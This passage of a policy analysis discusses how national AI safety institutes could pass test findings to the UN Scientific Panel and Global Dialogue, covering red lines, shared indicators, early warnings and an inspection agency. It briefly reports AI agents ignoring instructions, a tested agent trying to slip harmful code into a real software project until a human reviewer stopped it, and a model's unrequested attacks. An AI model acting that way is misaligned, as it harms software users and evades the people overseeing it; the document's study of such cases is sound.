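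Much of it supports the case for independent testing. The Panel found that AI capabilities are advancing faster than the ability to measure or govern them. Companies design most of the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly receive the data developers choose to share. Without independent assessment like that for medicines and aircraft, the Panel wrote, "assurance of safety largely depends on developer goodwill". It also noted that nobody outside the companies verifies the thresholds at which companies restrict their models.

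The Panel suggested that building national and regional AI safety institutes might help countries that lack expertise. It was more critical of current cooperation between institutes and others, and listed the institutes' Network among several forums that are each "thematic, partial and ad hoc". The Panel does not prescribe policy, but it described a permanent UN platform for developers, governments and scientists as one promising option.

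The Panel proposed no red lines, but some of its findings are relevant to them, especially its conclusion that there are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will follow instructions and that there is growing evidence that they sometimes don't. It was more cautious about biological weapons, writing that AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop dangerous biological agents but that the extent of the risk is poorly understood.

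The Panel reviewed other people's research and didn't repeat any tests. According to the United Nations, its technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said at the launch that the realities in the report were "independently verified", which overstates what the Panel did. For example, the report's account of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber abilities relies mainly on Anthropic, which made the model, and on Mozilla, which used it to find flaws in the Firefox browser. Because the Panel was worried about relying on developers, UK AISI's own test of the model, published in April, would have been a natural source, though the Panel had only three months to look for evidence.

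### What did governments conclude in Geneva?

The Panel presented its report at the first Global Dialogue, on 6–7 July 2026. More than 3,000 people took part, including over 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The EU called the Dialogue the first dedicated meeting of all UN members on governing AI in its statement *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026).

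According to IISD, a research institute that follows UN meetings, UN secretary-general António Guterres told the Dialogue that red lines should be one of four priorities, alongside safety, capacity and transparency. *Drawing the Line* (2026), by campaigners at Global Partners Digital, also called for clear prohibitions on AI systems and uses that pose unacceptable risks to human rights. The UN human rights office helped run a side event on making such limits workable. According to the Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together*, participants argued that some systems are incompatible with human dignity and that governments should ban or suspend them. They also wanted communities affected by AI to help decide where to draw the lines.

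Red lines did not make it into the main conclusions. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas in which the co-chairs saw views converging:

- AI's promise for development, provided countries weigh it against the risks
- the need to close gaps in computing power, skills and institutions
- the protection of human rights, especially children's
- the need for international cooperation, in which the UN can bring everyone together

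None of the four mentions red lines or testing bodies. The co-chairs were looking for points that hardly any government would dispute, so the omission doesn't show that governments rejected red lines. A government that wants a red line in the 2027 text will have to propose it, because the first summary contains little to build on.

### How is the International AI Safety Report different?

Before the Panel reviewed the evidence, governments at the Bletchley summit in 2023 commissioned a similar review, now called the International AI Safety Report. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) led more than 100 experts in writing the second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026*. UK AISI has provided the secretariat, which organises the work, but the experts had full discretion over the content.

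| | International AI Safety Report | UN Scientific Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked for it | Governments at the Bletchley summit | The UN General Assembly |
| Who writes it | Over 100 experts, led by Bengio | 40 members, with Bengio and Ressa as co-chairs |
| Role of governments | 29 countries nominated advisers, as did the EU, the OECD and the UN | The General Assembly appoints the members |
| Subject | Capabilities, risks and safeguards of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and effects of AI in general, except military uses |
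| Main audience | AI summits, such as India's in February 2026 | The Global Dialogue and the General Assembly |

The Safety Report goes deeper into the questions institutes study, and its authors can draw directly on UK AISI's expertise. The Panel has a stronger claim to speak to the whole world because every UN member could take part in creating it. Neither tells governments what to do. *International AI safety report 2026* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, notes that the Safety Report makes no specific policy recommendations.

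The Panel's report cites the Safety Report many times, including for its point about developer goodwill, so an institute's finding can reach the UN even if the Panel never reads the original study. But a diplomat who sees the same claim in both reports shouldn't count it as two independent confirmations, especially since Bengio helped to lead both.

### Which routes can a finding take?

An institute can influence the UN in several ways, but only some of them are in use.

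| Route | What has happened so far | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Research that the Panel cites | The Panel used UK AISI's persuasion study | In use |
| The International AI Safety Report | The Panel cites it repeatedly | In use |
| Written submissions to the Dialogue | Civil-society groups have sent them; none from an institute found | Open to institutes |
| Informal advice to the Panel | The resolution allows it; no public example from an institute found | Open to institutes |
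| Seconded experts | The first report credits no institute with providing staff | Possible, not in use |
| Shared definitions and indicators | Costa Rica suggested a first set by 2027 | Proposed |
| Early warnings | No agreed channel found | An idea only |
| Training for other countries | Institutes share software and guides; the Panel suggests building new institutes | Partly in use |

#### Submissions and people

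The organisers of the Geneva meeting received about 1,600 written submissions, according to an automatic transcript of the opening session (United Nations, *Setting the Scene*). In one, CCG and GNI (2026), two groups that work on technology and rights, asked the Dialogue to build on the Panel's work on safe AI. An institute could explain in a submission what its results mean for a proposed rule, which a scientific paper seldom does. But most institutes belong to governments, so ministers might insist on approving the text. Other countries would probably read a submission from UK AISI as the British position.

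Informal advice would be easier. The Panel may consult outside experts, and the testers could have told it how far to trust a particular result. An institute could also lend someone to the secretariat for a few months. Staff from the United Nations University and from UN agencies helped draft the first report. Someone who has run cyber ranges would know what to ask about a developer's claims. To protect the Panel's independence, the person on loan should answer to the Panel during that time and stay out of any section on their own institute's work.

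Experts and diplomats also meet outside the formal process. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, described a meeting of scientists, policymakers and campaigners during the 2025 General Assembly that included a discussion of red lines. Such meetings are useful for making contacts, but the public can't see what influence they have.

#### Definitions and indicators

In Geneva, Costa Rica suggested that groups of countries aim for "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027. *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026), from the British think tank Chatham House, explains that this would mean agreeing on terms, risk categories, documents, incident reports and ways of testing models in several languages. Chatham House considers these measures technical enough to progress even when governments disagree, and thinks Britain is well placed to gather support for them.

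Even a simple term like AI "incident" can be hard to define. In July 2026 an agent that UK AISI was testing tried to get harmful code into a real software project, and a human reviewer stopped it. A rule requiring governments to report incidents would cover this case only if the definition included near misses as well as actual harm. The institutes have seen both kinds of case, so they could draft a definition and show diplomats what each version would leave out.

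The institutes could also supply a few indicators for the Panel to publish every year. One might be the share of a fixed set of simulated networks that the best model can take over with $1,000 of computing. Governments could then see whether a danger was growing without understanding each new test. The institutes would have to keep some networks unchanged for several years, even after building harder ones, so that the figures were comparable.

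#### Early warnings

The UN's timetable is slow compared with the technology. UK AISI published its Zero Energy results on 1 December 2026, five months before the Panel will present its next annual report in May 2027. If open-weight models are four to six months behind the frontier, as Haigh estimates, anyone could download a model with similar abilities by about the time the results reach the Dialogue.

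The Panel can issue short briefs on particular subjects and update the General Assembly up to twice a year, without waiting for its annual report. If institutes began to send one another short warnings about models that had failed an agreed test, they could also send these warnings to the Panel's co-chairs. The Panel could then ask a second institute to check the result before publishing a brief.

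Such an arrangement would be most useful to countries without an institute, which now learn of dangers from the news. But a government might stop its institute from sending a warning about a domestic company.

#### Training

Many countries couldn't do much with a warning at present. The Panel cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the main discussions on AI governance. It adds that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models.

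A small state might start with a few people who can read a test report critically and run existing tests in local languages, rather than build its own version of UK AISI. The Panel gives the example of an AI-powered scam in East Africa that uses mobile money and a local language, which testers in London could easily miss. Neighbouring countries could share one institute. Free software such as UK AISI's Inspect reduces the cost, but somebody would still have to pay for staff and computing.

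### One finding from London to Geneva

*Science* published UK AISI's research on political persuasion in December 2025, and seven months later the Panel used the study in its chapters on public information and democracy. The Panel reported that further training could make a model up to 51% more persuasive and that the right prompts could add another 27%. It concluded that persuasion depends on how companies build and deploy a system, so rules should cover the system's design as well as individual false posts. The Panel's reference names the researchers but not the institute, so few diplomats would have known that a government body had done the work.

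Each later stage included less detail about persuasion. The Panel's executive summary mentions persuasive content but gives none of these figures. After the Panel presented the report to governments in Geneva, the co-chairs' four areas of agreement left out persuasion. The closest is a general commitment to human rights and the protection of children.

The next opportunity is the consultation before the Dialogue of May 2027. A government could propose, for instance, that states forbid companies from secretly training chatbots to change voters' opinions. UK AISI or another institute could then help make the wording testable. The 51% figure wouldn't be enough, because it is a relative increase, and negotiators would need to know how many people changed their minds and for how long. If governments agreed on a text, the General Assembly could include it in the review of the Global Digital Compact.

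That would still be only a recommendation. Each country would have to pass its own law, and its regulator would need testers to enforce it.

### What changed in September 2026?

When world leaders met in New York two months after the Geneva Dialogue, President Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. That makes a binding UN agreement unlikely while he is in office. It may leave more room for shared methods of measurement, because his government still runs a testing centre and belongs to the Network, and a common way to count successful attacks wouldn't oblige the US to forbid anything.

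On 23 September, the Security Council heard from Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, according to the Associated Press. Developers of the most capable systems know them well but have an interest in how governments respond. Five days later, UK AISI published its results on GPT-6 Astra's unrequested attacks, which looked much worse than OpenAI's own results. If an institute gave evidence alongside the companies, Council members could at least ask why their results differed.

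The US and China made the month's most important agreement outside the UN. After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping, the US announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November. A month earlier, Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* had described the two countries as moving apart, with China promoting its own international structure.

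Companies in these two countries make almost all the leading general-purpose models, so an agreement between them could do more than a resolution that both ignored. Their testers could begin by agreeing on what counts as an incident. But other countries would learn about a danger only if the two governments chose to tell them. Passing incident reports to the Panel, with secrets removed, would be one way to connect the two processes.

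Britain and France are also working partly outside the UN, through Burnham's Manchester Compact and Macron's Paris Call. Smaller groups can move faster, and a text that works for them could go to the General Assembly later, though countries that join late would have less chance to shape it.

### What would a stronger body leave to the institutes?

Some people want an international body that does more than review research. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposed a Global Frontier AI Evaluation Framework linked to the Panel. This would be a fairly modest step because national institutes could run the tests and the Panel could use the results.

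The International Dialogues on AI Safety, whose scientists wrote the Beijing red lines, went further in its *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, proposing an international body that would begin by coordinating national authorities. Over time, the body could set standards and commit to methods for checking that countries enforce them, with market access again depending on compliance. Developers would still answer to their national authorities.

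The best-known model for a stronger body is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. Under the usual agreement, a country keeps its own accounts of its nuclear material, and the agency's inspectors verify those accounts with their own measurements. An AI agency could likewise work alongside national institutes. Each institute would test the models that its country's developers make, and international inspectors would check its methods, repeat some of the tests and investigate anything suspicious.

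This would suit the institutes, which already have staff, software and relationships with developers. They would also be less tempted to test a leading company from their own country leniently, because someone else might repeat the test. A country without an institute could ask the agency to test a model.

The comparison has serious weaknesses, though. Inspectors can weigh uranium, but there is no agreed unit for how dangerous a model is, and a test that works this year may be too easy next year. Unlike uranium, a stolen model can be copied. The large data centres where companies train models are harder to hide, so inspectors might do better to monitor those, although this would tell them little about what a finished model can do.

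Politics may be a bigger obstacle. The treaty that makes nuclear inspections compulsory for most countries doesn't impose them on the five states it recognises as nuclear powers. If an AI treaty gave the United States and China a similar exemption, inspectors would have no right to see most frontier models. Nuclear inspections also took years to set up. President Eisenhower proposed the nuclear agency in 1953, it began work in 1957, and the treaty opened for signature in 1968.

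For now, a network of national institutes that check one another's work seems more realistic than an agency with inspectors. The members could start by letting a second institute repeat any test they want to submit to the UN. If governments later agreed on an agency, it could take over methods that had already been tried.

### Is the UN the right place?

Critics can fairly say that the institutes' evidence comes from a few rich countries. The Panel is more representative than the Network, with eight members from African countries, three from Latin America and two from China. But it can only review tests that someone has run, and it warned that research on AI's effects comes mostly from wealthy, English-speaking settings.

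Governments could reduce this problem by paying for tests in places the institutes neglect. Kenya's fraud tasks in the joint exercise show that a country with little computing power can contribute something the others lack. The Panel could also state in each chapter which regions and languages the evidence covers. Otherwise, a red line might be based on tests in English and fail to protect people who use AI in Telugu or Kiswahili.

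National interest is a harder problem. The rules on conflicts of interest protect the Panel's judgement, but they don't stop a government from publishing only the test results that suit it. An institute may also be more willing to examine foreign models than domestic ones. The Panel also relies on voluntary donations, which for the first report came from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund.

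The UN can make these interests easier to see, though it can't remove them. The Panel could give more weight to results that institutes in different countries have reproduced, ideally including a Chinese laboratory. It could also record who ran each important test, who paid for it and whether the developer had a say in publication. Governments may cooperate reluctantly, but others could then see when an institute had obviously tested a model and said nothing about it.

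The Panel produced its first report within about three months of its first meeting, so the science can move fairly quickly. Agreement between governments takes much longer. A UN text that set an exact score for cyber attacks would probably be out of date before governments adopted it.

Governments could leave such numbers out and recommend that no developer release a model above an agreed level of danger until an independent body has judged its safeguards adequate. They could ask a smaller technical group to revise that level every few months. The group would need members from outside the Network. Otherwise, a few countries could change the meaning of a rule that most countries had approved. Limits on use need less revision, so they suit the UN's pace better.
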